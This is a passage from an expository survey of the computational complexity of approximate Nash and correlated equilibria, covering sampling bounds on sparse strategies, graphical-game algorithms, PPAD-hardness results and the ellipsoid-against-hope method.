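| 2 | 3.2 million | 742 |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 987 |
| 10 | 10^202 | 1,343 |
| 100 | 10^30,003 | 2,262 |

The draws must come from a Nash equilibrium, because distant players may be correlated in an arbitrary CE. If everyone's action depends on a single coin flip, so do all the tests, and the local lemma no longer helps. Colouring remains useful for exact equilibria with simple probabilities, as in the ring, since sampling usually introduces an error.

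With more than two actions, there are too many swap functions, and the remedy is again to sample twice. The local lemma first gives an ε/2-Nash equilibrium with at most b = (8/ε²)(ln(2m) + 2 ln d + 1) actions per player. Only m^b swap functions per player then matter, and a second use of the lemma gives an ε-CE with

K ≥ (8/ε²)(b ln m + ln(d² + 1) + 1)

joint actions. For a million actions and two neighbours, this is about 149 million at ε = 0.1, while colouring would need more than 10^17. If d is at most a fixed power of m, the bound is of order log²(m)/ε⁴. By the result of Soleymani and colleagues, no better order is possible in the range of ε that their theorem covers, because two-player games are graphical games of degree 1.

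Without a limit on the degree, the number of joint actions must sometimes grow with n. Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, report n-player games in which every ε-CCE uses at least on the order of

log n/(ε² log(1/ε))

joint actions, for any ε between 0 and 1/2. An AI system found the proof in four rounds after a researcher had pointed out the direction. This settles the question from Babichenko, Barman and Peretz about lists of constant length: a number that depends only on ε is not always enough. The sampling bound of order log(n)/ε² is therefore nearly the best possible for a fixed number of actions. Comparing the two local bounds also shows that such hard games cannot have sparse graphs. For fixed ε and a fixed number of actions, some player must have at least n^c neighbours, for some constant c > 0.

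### What treewidth governs

None of these bounds involves treewidth, but treewidth matters for finding an equilibrium. For example, the TreeNash algorithm of Kearns and colleagues works on trees, where fixing one player's strategy separates the players on one side from those on the other.

Choose any player as the root. Every other player V then has one neighbour W closer to the root, and perhaps other neighbours U₁, …, U_r further from it.

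1. Working from the leaves towards the root, the algorithm builds a table for each V. The entry for a pair of strategies (w, v) is "yes" if, when W plays w, V can play v and everyone beyond V can choose strategies so that V and all of them play best replies.
2. For a leaf, this means only that v is a best reply to w. For any other V, the algorithm looks for strategies u₁, …, u_r such that each outer neighbour's table says "yes" to (v, uᵢ) and v is a best reply to w and u₁, …, u_r together. It stores the strategies it finds.
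3. At the root, the algorithm picks a strategy that passes the same test. It then follows the stored strategies back out to the leaves.

Each player has infinitely many mixed strategies, so the tables cover only a grid of them, and a strategy needs only to be within ε of a best reply. For 300 players in a line with two actions each and ε = 0.1, a grid of 21 values is enough. The algorithm checks 21³ = 9,261 combinations for each player, or fewer than three million in all, while the whole grid contains 21^300 joint strategies. Kearns and colleagues also give an exact version that replaces the grid with unions of rectangles describing the "yes" entries, but the number of rectangles can grow exponentially with n.

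A player with d neighbours requires checking about (k + 1)^(d+1) combinations, so a fine grid takes a lot of computation. Ortiz points out that with the original grid of Kearns and colleagues, the running time grows like 2^(q²), where q is again the number of players in a neighbourhood. The game's description grows only like 2^q, so the running time is not polynomial in the size of the game, although Kearns and colleagues describe it that way. Ortiz's sparser grid reduces the running time to about q^q, which is quasi-polynomial in the size of the description.

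A ring becomes a line, which is a tree, once we fix the strategies of two adjacent players. Trying all 441 pairs of grid values multiplies the work by 441. For more complicated graphs, Kearns and colleagues merge players into groups until the groups form a tree, and the work grows exponentially with the size of the largest group. Ortiz shows that for fixed m, d and ε the search takes polynomial time if G′, the graph that links any two players who share a neighbourhood, has treewidth of order log n.

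The colouring used the same graph G′, but the number of colours can stay fixed while the treewidth grows. Put the players on a square board, each with up to four neighbours, and give the player in column x and row y the colour x + 2y modulo 5. A player and its neighbours then all have different colours. When each player has two actions, a board of any size therefore has a 0.1-CE with 40^5, or about 100 million, joint actions, and the sampling bound reduces this to 987. The treewidth of the board rises from 30 for a 30 × 30 board to 3,000 for a 3,000 × 3,000 one.

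The usual method for finding pure equilibria works through the graph piece by piece. For the smaller board, it takes time of order s^150, where s is the number of strategies per player. Here s is 41, because each grid strategy can count as a pure strategy. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* reduces the exponent from (d + 1) times the treewidth to ⌊2d/3 + 1⌋ times the treewidth, which is 90 for this board. It does this by storing only some of each player's neighbours at every stage, but 41^90 is still about 10^145. The paper also refutes a 2015 claim that the degree d could be removed from the exponent entirely.

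Ortiz and Kearns's NashProp runs a version of TreeNash on graphs with cycles. Each player treats every neighbour in turn as the one in the direction of the root. The algorithm starts with every table entry set to "yes" and changes an entry to "no" when it proves impossible. For a fixed degree, this part finishes in polynomial time, but the remaining "yes" entries may not fit together into an equilibrium. Searching for a combination that does can take exponential time.

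One can also reduce the width by giving up on satisfying some players. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, study directed graphs in which each vertex depends on at most two others. They show that deleting at most a quarter of the vertices leaves a graph of small width, and that deleting relatively few more splits it into groups of bounded size with no cyclic dependence between groups. In a game on such a graph, one can give the deleted players arbitrary strategies and then search a grid for each group in turn. This takes polynomial time and satisfies all but slightly more than a quarter of the players.

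Small degree alone probably does not make an approximate Nash equilibrium easy to find. With two actions and three neighbours per player, 881 joint actions are enough for a 0.1-CE in a game of any size. But *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) relies on the conjecture that finding a Nash equilibrium in such games to within some constant error takes time nearly exponential in n, even if a small fraction of the players may remain dissatisfied.

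## Does a short description make a Nash equilibrium easy to find or to play?

The sampling theorems suggest an argument about computation. For two players and a constant ε, it goes as follows:

1. Some ε-Nash equilibrium consists of two short lists of actions.
2. There are few pairs of short lists.
3. Anyone can check a pair quickly, by computing what each action earns on average against the opponent's list.
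4. Trying every pair therefore finds an equilibrium quickly.

The first and third statements are true. The second depends on what counts as few. Computer scientists measure this against the length of the game's description. They usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of that length.

### What exhaustive search achieves

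If both players have m actions, there are m^(2k) pairs of lists of length k. With k of order log(m)/ε², exhaustive search takes time m^(O(log(m)/ε²)). For fixed ε, this is quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows logarithmically with m. When m rises from a thousand to a million, m³ grows from 10^9 to 10^18, while m^(log₂ m) grows from about 10^30 to about 10^120.

Trying every pair of lists still takes far fewer checks than trying every pair of supports, as a search for an exact equilibrium might do. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, there are about 10^36,492 pairs of lists and about 10^602,060 pairs of supports. No computer could check that many pairs in either case, so the improvement matters only for the theory of the problem.

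With many players the exponents look much better. The full payoff table has N = n·m^n entries, and the players have m^(nk) combinations of lists, which is at most N^k. For constant ε, *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* and *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* derive these running times:

| Games | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|
| All games | N^(O(log N)) |
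| m at most a fixed power of n | N^(O(log log N)) |
| m constant | N^(O(log log log N)) |

In the second row, k is of order log n, which is at most about log log N. The third row counts strategies instead of lists. A player with two actions has only k + 1 different k-uniform strategies, so the exponent is of order log k.

For 100 players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, probabilities that are multiples of 1/990 are precise enough. That leaves 991^100 combinations to search, or about 10^300. The payoff table has N ≈ 10^32 entries, so the search takes roughly N^9.3 steps. The exponent is modest mainly because the table is itself too large to write down.

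### A lower bound that matches the search

NP-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm, but finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. Every game has an equilibrium, and Roughgarden explains that guaranteed existence and quick checking make the search easier than an NP-complete problem, under standard assumptions. Complexity theorists use the class PPAD instead. Its defining problem, End-of-Line, concerns a directed graph with 2^b vertices, too many to list. Two small circuits compute the vertices before and after any given one, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist but may be exponentially many steps away.

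Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD if ε shrinks like a power of 1/m. Short lists of pure strategies don't help there, because the bound on their length, log(m)/ε², soon exceeds m. *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even if all payoffs are 0 or 1 and each row and column of both matrices has at most three ones. With at most two ones per row and column, a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

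For constant ε, the short lists make exhaustive search possible in quasi-polynomial time. If this case were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD could be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which few researchers expect. A lower bound therefore needs a more precise assumption. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein assumed that End-of-Line takes time 2^s, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where s is the length of the circuits' description. He proved that, under this assumption, there is a constant ε for which finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game requires time m^((log m)^(1 − o(1))), where the o(1) term vanishes as m grows. This bound almost matches the running time of exhaustive search.

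Counting actions shows where the exponent log m comes from. Suppose a game with q players, two actions each and few links between players takes time 2^q to solve approximately. Divide the players into about √q blocks of √q players. In a new game for two players, each action names a block and chooses an action for everyone in it, so the number of actions, m, is roughly 2^(√q). Then q is about (log₂ m)², and 2^q is about m^(log₂ m). About one link connects two random blocks of this size, which is enough for the payoffs to reflect the original game. A side game of hide-and-seek, like Althöfer's, stops the two players from neglecting some of the blocks. Rubinstein starts from a fixed-point problem with q coordinates instead of a game with q players, but the count is similar.

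His assumption is modelled on the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many constraints on three yes-or-no variables each. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted that hypothesis with an algorithm found by AI, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) comes with a computer-checked proof. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms don't contradict the assumption about PPAD, because they reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors, which that assumption already allows. The algorithms have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Even so, the refutation is a reason for somewhat less confidence in the assumption about PPAD.

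#### The factor 1/ε²

Exhaustive search also has 1/ε² in its exponent. According to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, this too is essentially unavoidable when ε shrinks slowly as m grows. The bound is weaker if both players use blocks of the same size t. Two random blocks then share about t²/q links, and the payoffs shrink by that factor. An error of ε therefore requires t to be about √(εq), which yields only m^(log(m)/ε).

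The stronger proof gives one player large blocks and the other small blocks of size t, so that any two blocks still share about one link. Listing every setting of a large block would take too many actions, so the first player gets about 2^t settings, chosen so that mixtures of them can imitate any setting that is not too extreme. The payoffs then shrink only by a factor of about t/√q, so a t of about ε√q is enough. Then q is about (log m)²/ε², and 2^q becomes m^(log(m)/ε²).

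This proof starts from games in which a small fraction of the players may be dissatisfied, so it needs another assumption, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. A generalized circuit is a network of arithmetic gates, possibly with loops, in which each node must be given a value so that every gate is satisfied. The conjecture is that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within an error of ε. Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed it in 2016 as a way to prove the quasi-polynomial bound, which Rubinstein then proved without it.

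In April 2026 the conjecture was still open. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) had just shown that a natural problem about market prices is hard to solve to within a constant error exactly if the conjecture is true. OpenAI proved it later that year, with a reduction that makes the problem only slightly longer. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (October 2026) still lists it as a hypothesis. With the proof, the lower bound with 1/ε² depends only on the assumption that End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time.

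#### Larger errors with more players

Rubinstein's bound holds for some small constant ε, while polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger values. The smallest ε they guarantee is now about 0.3095 for two players and 1/2 for three. Deng and colleagues show that, if Rubinstein's assumption is correct, no fixed ε below 1 can be achieved in polynomial time for every number of players. Their reduction turns a hard game with few players into one with more players, though still a constant number, so that even a very poor approximate equilibrium of the new game can be used to find a good one for the original.

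Each player in the new game submits a sequence of t joint actions of the old game, one per round. A joint action scores well in a round if its parts are good replies to the average of all submissions for that round. In each round, a filter reduces the total weight of the sequences to a fixed fraction r of its previous value, without reducing the weight of those with high scores. A player gets 1 if their sequence keeps its full weight to the end and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most r^t. Suppose the average submission is not close to an equilibrium of the old game in any round. Then a sequence of the best-scoring joint actions would almost certainly keep its full weight, and every player could gain close to 1 by switching to it. For any ε below 1, this gain exceeds ε if t and the number of players are large enough, so the submissions could not form an ε-equilibrium of the new game.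 In any such ε-equilibrium, the average submission in at least one round must therefore be close to an equilibrium of the old game.

### Guessing without looking at the game

Exhaustive search uses the payoffs only to check candidate equilibria. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou call an algorithm oblivious if it draws candidates from a fixed distribution and likewise uses the payoffs only to check them. In 2009 they proved that no oblivious algorithm finds ε-Nash equilibria of all two-player games in polynomial time for every constant ε. Their lower bound is close to the running time of exhaustive search and doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

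A disguised version of Althöfer's hide-and-seek game shows why. The hider has m actions, but only a secret set of ℓ = log₂ m of them are real locations, and the rest always lose. The seeker again searches half of the real locations. The value of the game is still 1/2, so in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε < 1/8 the hider's strategy must guarantee an expected payoff of more than 1/4.

Now fix a candidate strategy for the hider and call an action heavy if its probability is at least 1/(4ℓ). At most 4ℓ actions are heavy. If no more than half of the real locations were heavy, the seeker could search all of those, and the remaining locations would have a total probability below 1/4. So more than half of the real locations must be among the heavy actions. For a randomly chosen secret set, the chance of this is at most

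(16ℓ/m)^(ℓ/2).

With about a million actions there are 20 real locations, and a more careful count puts the chance near 10^(−40). Every oblivious algorithm must therefore test an enormous number of candidates on some games of this kind. Yet linear programming solves these games in polynomial time because they are zero-sum, and anyone reading the payoff table can see which of the hider's actions ever win. The limit on oblivious algorithms does not apply to algorithms that use the payoffs to decide where to search.

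### Finding the smallest or the best equilibrium

Once any approximate equilibrium is known, a sparse one is easy to obtain. Given an ε/2-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, we can draw a list of pure strategies from each player's mixed strategy. If the lists estimate every relevant payoff to within ε/6, which takes on the order of log(m)/ε² draws, then choosing uniformly from them is an ε-Nash equilibrium. So requiring lists of this length makes the problem no harder, except that the starting equilibrium must have half the error.

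Requiring an approximate equilibrium to use even shorter lists of strategies can make it harder to find. The evidence comes from the planted-clique problem. In a graph with v vertices where each pair is linked with probability 1/2, the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all linked to one another, has about 2 log₂ v members. The problem is to find a somewhat larger clique that was hidden in the graph by adding all the links within a set of vertices. Searching all sets of this size takes quasi-polynomial time. Known polynomial-time algorithms succeed only if the hidden clique has on the order of √v vertices.

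Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, show that several tasks are as hard as finding a planted clique with C log v vertices, for a constant C:

- finding an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε < 1/2 whose total payoff is close to that of the best exact equilibrium;
- finding one in which each player uses at most C′ log m actions, for a suitable constant C′;
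- deciding whether a game has two clearly different ε-Nash equilibria, for small ε.

The constant C′ must be fairly small. The polynomial-time algorithm finds a 0.3095-equilibrium, and sampling from it gives an approximate equilibrium with an error below 1/2 and lists of length O(log m). Finding an equilibrium with that error can therefore be hard only when the lists must be shorter than some multiple of log m.

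In these games, each player can choose a vertex of the graph, and both get a payoff α if the two vertices are linked or equal. Each player also has many extra actions that each win against a random selection of the opponent's vertices. For any small set of vertices, some extra action wins against all of them, as in the random games that require long lists. So the players can reliably earn α only by randomizing over many vertices that are nearly all linked to one another. Two such sets are enough to reconstruct the clique.

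Austrin and colleagues warned against reading their results as evidence about unconstrained equilibria. They argued that the tasks they studied are hard because these are approximate versions of NP-complete problems. At ε = 1/2, a polynomial-time algorithm even finds an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is at least that of the best exact one. Rubinstein later gave evidence that finding *any* ε-Nash equilibrium is hard.

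### Short answers to games with short descriptions

In a graphical game the payoff tables are small, so exhaustive search is no longer fast relative to the size of the input. If each player has two actions and a limited number of neighbours, a constant number of bits per player is enough to describe an ε-Nash equilibrium, however many players there are. Finding one is still PPAD-hard, and there is a short proof of this using a problem called Pure-Circuit.

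The puzzle is to mark each node in a network of gates, possibly with loops, as 0, 1 or undecided. A NAND gate has two inputs, and its output must be 0 if both are 1, must be 1 if at least one is 0, and can be anything otherwise. A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. Both outputs must copy an input of 0 or 1, but if the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Without PURIFY gates, marking every node undecided would solve the puzzle. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos had proved, before their work on markets, that solving it with PURIFY gates is PPAD-hard.

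To turn the puzzle into a game, make each node a player with actions 0 and 1.

1. **NAND.** The output player gets 1 for playing 0 if both input players play 1, and gets 1 for playing 1 if they do not. All other outcomes pay 0.
2. **PURIFY.** Each output player gets 1 for playing 1 if the input player also plays 1, and 0 if the input player plays 0. Playing 0 pays one of the output players 1/3 for certain and the other 2/3.

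Suppose the input player of a PURIFY gate plays 1 with probability p. The two actions differ in value by |p − 1/3| for one output player and by |p − 2/3| for the other. At least one of these differences is 1/6 or more. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player gives an action that is worse by at least 1/6 a probability of at most 6ε. We mark a node 0 if its player plays 1 with probability at most 1/6, 1 if the probability is at least 5/6, and undecided otherwise. At ε = 1/36 every gate is then satisfied, so any 1/36-Nash equilibrium solves the puzzle.

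Each payoff here depends on at most two other players. The rounding argument for graphical games shows that probabilities in multiples of 1/72 are precise enough, so each player has only 73 possible strategies, and seven bits are enough to specify one. With 100 players, the equilibrium takes 700 bits to describe, the game takes 800 payoffs, and checking a candidate takes a fraction of a second. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of players, and for 100 players it is 73^100, or about 10^186.

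The problem stays hard as the allowed error ε grows, until ε is large enough to make it trivial. In a two-action game this happens at 1/2, because if every player tosses a fair coin, nobody can gain more than 1/2 by switching strategy. Deng and colleagues recount that Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved PPAD-hardness for every constant ε below 1/2, and for every ε below 1 in the case of well-supported equilibria. Because the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture has been proved, we also know that the problem remains PPAD-hard when some small constant fraction of players may be dissatisfied, even if each player has only three neighbours.

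#### One action per player

A pure equilibrium is the sparsest kind, since each player uses a single action. In an n-player game with two actions per player, n bits describe it. But a graphical game may have no pure equilibrium, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete even if no neighbourhood has more than three members. The short description therefore guarantees neither that a pure equilibrium exists nor that it is easy to find. If the full payoff table is given, one can check every joint action in time polynomial in the size of the table.

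Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, determine which graphs make the problem easy. They draw an arrow from each player to every player whose payoff they affect, and assume that no payoff depends on more than a fixed number of others. A player who affects nobody can choose a best reply after everyone else has chosen, so one can remove that player and repeat until no such player is left. Under standard assumptions, a class of graphs allows a polynomial-time algorithm if and only if the graphs that remain have bounded treewidth. For example, if players stand in a line and each wants to copy the player in front, this process removes everyone, and choosing best replies from front to back finds a pure equilibrium.

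#### A short rule can be harder to find than a short list

The form of the description can matter as much as its length. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games that move from state to state, where one of the players controls the moves between states. A mediator can draw a complete plan for both players at the start from a short list of plans, and a suitable list is easy to compute. Alternatively, the mediator can draw a fresh recommendation in every state, with probabilities that depend only on that state. If each player has two actions, this rule takes four probabilities per state. Finding such a rule is PPAD-hard for some constant error if it must leave no player with a profitable deviation from any state onwards.

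### Many solutions instead of one

The games in which random guessing works best have equilibria that spread probability over many actions. Suppose a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium in which no action has probability above c/m, for some constant c. Each player must then use at least m/c actions. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that in these small-probability games, drawing lists of actions uniformly at random finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

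The reason is that many lists work. Lists of k = 2 ln(8m)/ε² actions drawn from the equilibrium succeed at least half the time. Any particular pair of lists is at most c^(2k) times as likely to come from the equilibrium as from uniform draws. Uniform draws therefore succeed with probability at least 1/(2c^(2k)), and the expected number of attempts is at most

2c^(2k) = 2·(8m)^(4 ln(c)/ε²).

This is polynomial in m for fixed c and ε, but the exponent can be large. When ε = 0.1, it is about 4 for c = 1.01 and about 277 for c = 2.

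The entropy theorem in *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* extends this to more players and to equilibria with a few likelier actions. Entropy, measured in bits, is at most n log₂ m with n players and m actions each. If some Nash equilibrium has entropy H, uniform draws of k actions per player find an ε-Nash equilibrium after at most

4·2^(k(n log₂ m − H))

attempts on average. The proof counts the good lists. Lists drawn from the equilibrium have entropy kH and are almost always good, which is possible only if at least 2^(kH)/4 of the m^(nk) combinations of lists are good. If H falls short of the maximum by at most a constant, the expected number of attempts is polynomial in m and n.

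As printed, the theorem is only of theoretical use, because it requires k to be at least e^(16/ε²), which is e^1600 at ε = 0.1. Its advantage over the direct comparison is that it tolerates exceptions. For example, suppose a player with a million actions uses one of them with probability 1/1,000 and spreads the rest of the probability evenly over the others. That action is a thousand times likelier than under uniform play, but the entropy is less than 0.01 bits below the maximum.

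Very sparse equilibria are also easy to find. If a two-player game has an exact equilibrium with s actions per player, one can find it by testing every pair of supports of that size with linear programming, which takes polynomial time for constant s. The hard games lie between these extremes, because their equilibria use too many actions to search all supports quickly but so few that random guessing is unlikely to find them.

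Random games usually have an equilibrium with two actions per player, which takes slightly more than m³ steps to find. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that one exists with probability 1 − O(1/log m) when payoffs are drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. When there is none, the search falls back on the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a general method that may take up to about 2.598^m steps. With a fallback this slow, a failure probability of 1/log m is too high for the average running time to be polynomial.

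Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, solve this problem for games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They look first for a pure equilibrium, then for one with a chosen number of actions, and use Lemke–Howson only as a last resort. The search for small equilibria must fail with probability at most about 2.598^(−m). If p is at least 0.977/√m, pure equilibria are enough, because the chance that no joint action pays both players 1 is

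(1 − p²)^(m²) ≤ e^(−p²m²),

which is as small as required.

For most smaller p, the algorithm looks for cycles in which each action wins against the next. Suppose a cycle contains s actions of each player, and no action of either player wins against more than one of the opponent's actions on the cycle. If both players mix uniformly over their s actions, each gets 1/s and no deviation earns more, so this is an exact equilibrium. The method runs in polynomial expected time for nearly all values of p, with narrow gaps near 1/m and 1/√m. These games are easy because they happen to have sparse exact equilibria, not because of the logarithmic lists that exist in every game.

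### Simple strategies for limited players

The theorem can also be applied to behaviour. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and ability settle for options that are good enough. Ariel Rubinstein (not the Rubinstein who proved the lower bound) later studied players who prefer simpler strategies, for example in a model where finite machines play a repeated game and each state carries a penalty. An ε-Nash equilibrium with short lists seems to suit such players, because they tolerate a small loss and need to remember only a few actions.

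The lists are short only relative to the total number of actions. With a million actions, the sampling theorem's upper bound is 3,041 actions per player at ε = 0.1 and 487 at ε = 0.25. A particular game may have smaller lists, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. A computer can easily store a list of this size, but few people would consider it a simple plan.

The complexity of carrying out a strategy differs from the complexity of choosing it. Rubinstein's measure of a machine's complexity likewise counts the states the machine uses in play but not the reasoning needed to select the machine. A player who is given a list of 3,041 actions can follow it by drawing a random number, but finding the list may be far beyond that player's ability.

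The treaties that Lipton and colleagues imagine avoid part of this difficulty, because they need not be equilibria and can use shorter lists. But a player can cheat by favouring some of the permitted actions, and others could detect this only from a long record of play. The treaties also require negotiation beforehand and some penalty afterwards, neither of which is part of the original game.

#### Testing for equilibrium

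Short lists are more useful to an outside observer who tests for equilibrium by recording how often each player uses each action. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* gives a test for a δ-Nash equilibrium that accepts if these frequencies form a (δ + ε/2)-Nash equilibrium. The test reliably rejects only strategies that are not a (δ + ε)-Nash equilibrium. Some gap of this kind is necessary because, for any fixed number of observations, strategies just inside the δ limit and strategies just outside it can be too similar to tell apart.

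For a hundred players with two actions each, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, the published formula requires 113,686 rounds. The sharper estimate for payoffs against random lists reduces this to 8,802. The observer must also know the payoffs, and the players must keep using the same mixed strategies independently in every round, which players who are still learning do not do.

The same calculation implies a kind of short-run stability. If players are in an equilibrium but know each other's strategies only from past actions, then after relatively few rounds the observed frequencies probably give no player an incentive of more than ε to deviate. This helps to explain why players who have reached an equilibrium might stay there.

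### How would the players get there?

A game may have many equilibria, and an existence theorem doesn't determine which one the players should choose. If they choose strategies from different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium, as when Alice and Bob chose different restaurants. Short lists do little to solve this problem, because the theorem doesn't provide an equilibrium that both players know. If they already know the same exact equilibrium, they don't need to agree on particular lists, because lists they draw from it privately will form an approximate equilibrium with high probability.

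A rule for learning through repeated play faces the same computational limits as any other algorithm, because a computer can simulate it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses the fact that, if PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, every polynomial-time algorithm fails to find an approximate equilibrium in infinitely many two-player games when the allowed error shrinks as the games grow. Any learning rule that takes polynomially many easily computed steps must therefore fail in the same way. For constant ε, Rubinstein's lower bound leads to the same conclusion under his stronger assumption.

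Finding an approximate equilibrium can require a lot of communication when players know only their own payoffs. Babichenko and Rubinstein proved, without relying on any conjecture, that for small constant ε, two such players must exchange at least m^c bits to find an ε-Nash equilibrium, for some constant c > 0. Yet such an equilibrium can be described in on the order of log²(m)/ε² bits. In n-player games with two actions each, the communication needed can be exponential in n, even if a small fraction of the players are allowed not to play approximate best responses. These bounds hold even if the players have unlimited computing power, so the difficulty is in combining the information spread among them.

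These worst-case results don't rule out quick learning in zero-sum games, in most random games, or in games whose payoffs clearly favour one outcome. Many games that people actually play may belong to these easier classes, but the sparse-support theorem is no evidence that they do, because it applies equally to all games.

The players may not need to find the equilibrium themselves, because a regulator, a custom or a published standard can supply it. For two players with a million actions each and ε = 0.1, an announcement of both players' lists of actions takes about 122,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, though whoever writes it still has to find the lists. Each player can check the announcement privately, using only their own payoffs, by computing a million averages of 3,041 numbers each. If both find that they could gain at most 0.1 by deviating, neither has much reason to ignore it.

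## Why correlated equilibria are easy to compute, and what a limit on joint actions changes

The graphical games built from NAND and PURIFY gates have Nash equilibria that take seven bits per player to write down, but finding one is PPAD-hard. However, *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2008) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a correlated equilibrium (CE) of these games and of most other many-player games with short descriptions.

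The usual linear program for a CE has a variable for each of the m^n joint actions, so it is fast only relative to the size of the full payoff table. The 2008 algorithm avoids writing down all these variables, but it assumes that the number of actions per player is at most a fixed power of the length of the game's description, and that each player's expected payoff can be computed quickly when all players randomize independently.

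### Running an algorithm on a problem with no solution

An exact CE has to satisfy nm(m − 1) conditions, one for each player i and each replacement of a recommended action j with another action j′. Suppose a game had no CE. By linear programming duality, there would then be weights yᵢ(j, j′) ≥ 0, one per condition, such that every joint action a satisfies

G(a) = Σᵢ Σ_j′ yᵢ(aᵢ, j′) · [uᵢ(j′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≥ 1.

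If such weights existed, G would average at least 1 under any distribution, so every distribution would violate some condition. The search for these weights is called the dual problem. For 100 players with two actions each, it has only 200 unknowns but 2^100 constraints.

No weights can meet all the constraints, because for any weights there is a product distribution under which G averages exactly 0. If player i switches from action j to j′ at rate yᵢ(j, j′), the long-run frequencies of i's actions form a mixed strategy that these switches leave unchanged. In the product distribution, each player uses such a strategy independently of the others, so each player's expected weighted gains add up to zero.

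In matching pennies, for example, suppose the matcher's weight is 3 for switching from heads to tails and 1 for switching back, and the mismatcher's weight is 2 for each switch. The matcher's flows balance when heads has probability 1/4, because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. The mismatcher's flows balance when heads has probability 1/2.

| Matcher, mismatcher | Matcher's weighted gain | Mismatcher's weighted gain | G | Probability |
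|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | −3 | 2 | −1 | 1/8 |
| heads, tails | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1/8 |
| tails, heads | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3/8 |
| tails, tails | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3/8 |

The average of G is 0, so these weights fail.

The ellipsoid algorithm is a general method for solving linear inequalities. It keeps an ellipsoid that must contain a solution if there is one, tests the centre, and uses an inequality that the centre violates to shrink the ellipsoid. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run it on the dual problem even though they know it has no solution, and call this "ellipsoid against hope". Each centre is a set of weights, and the product distribution that shows these weights are not a solution gives the violated inequality.

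After polynomially many steps, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. The product distributions collected so far together rule out every set of weights. By duality again, some mixture of them is an exact CE, and a small linear program finds the mixing probabilities. Carathéodory's theorem implies that at most nm(m − 1) + 1 of the product distributions are needed.

The only payoff information the algorithm uses is expected payoffs under product distributions. In a graphical game, each is a sum over one neighbourhood. In a congestion game, players choose sets of roads and the delay on a road depends on how many players use it, so the algorithm computes the distribution of that number by adding one player at a time.

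### Replacing products with joint actions

Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown later modified the algorithm to output a list of joint actions. They use the method of conditional probabilities, which also produced the greedy lists for zero-sum games. Since G averages 0 under the product distribution, player 1 has some action for which the average, given that action, is at most 0. The algorithm fixes that action, then does the same for player 2, and so on. This produces a single joint action a with G(a) ≤ 0, which violates one of the original constraints. In the matching-pennies example, both of the matcher's actions leave an average of 0. Fixing heads for the matcher and then heads for the mismatcher gives a joint action with G = −1.

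The final linear program mixes joint actions instead of products. For 100 players with two actions each, the method finds a list of at most 201 joint actions, of the kind Germano and Lugosi had proved to exist, without searching through all 2^100 joint actions.

### Short lists of the best equilibria are hard to find

This algorithm's search is fast because the conditions for a CE are linear, there are few of them, and the expected payoffs are computable. The algorithm also produces a short list as a by-product, since there are few conditions.

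We can test this explanation on the best CE, the one with the highest total payoff. It also has a short list, because adding a coordinate for the total payoff to the argument from Carathéodory's theorem shows that nm(m − 1) + 2 joint actions suffice. Yet Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding a best CE is NP-hard in congestion games, in games whose payoffs add up over pairs of players, and in graphical games of bounded degree.

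For graphical games, the construction starts from a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. Each variable has a player who chooses "true" or "false" and always gets 0. Each clause has a player who names one of the clause's variables and gets 1 if that variable's player has made a choice that satisfies the clause. The clause players can all get 1 at once only if the formula is satisfiable, and in that case a single joint action is a best CE.

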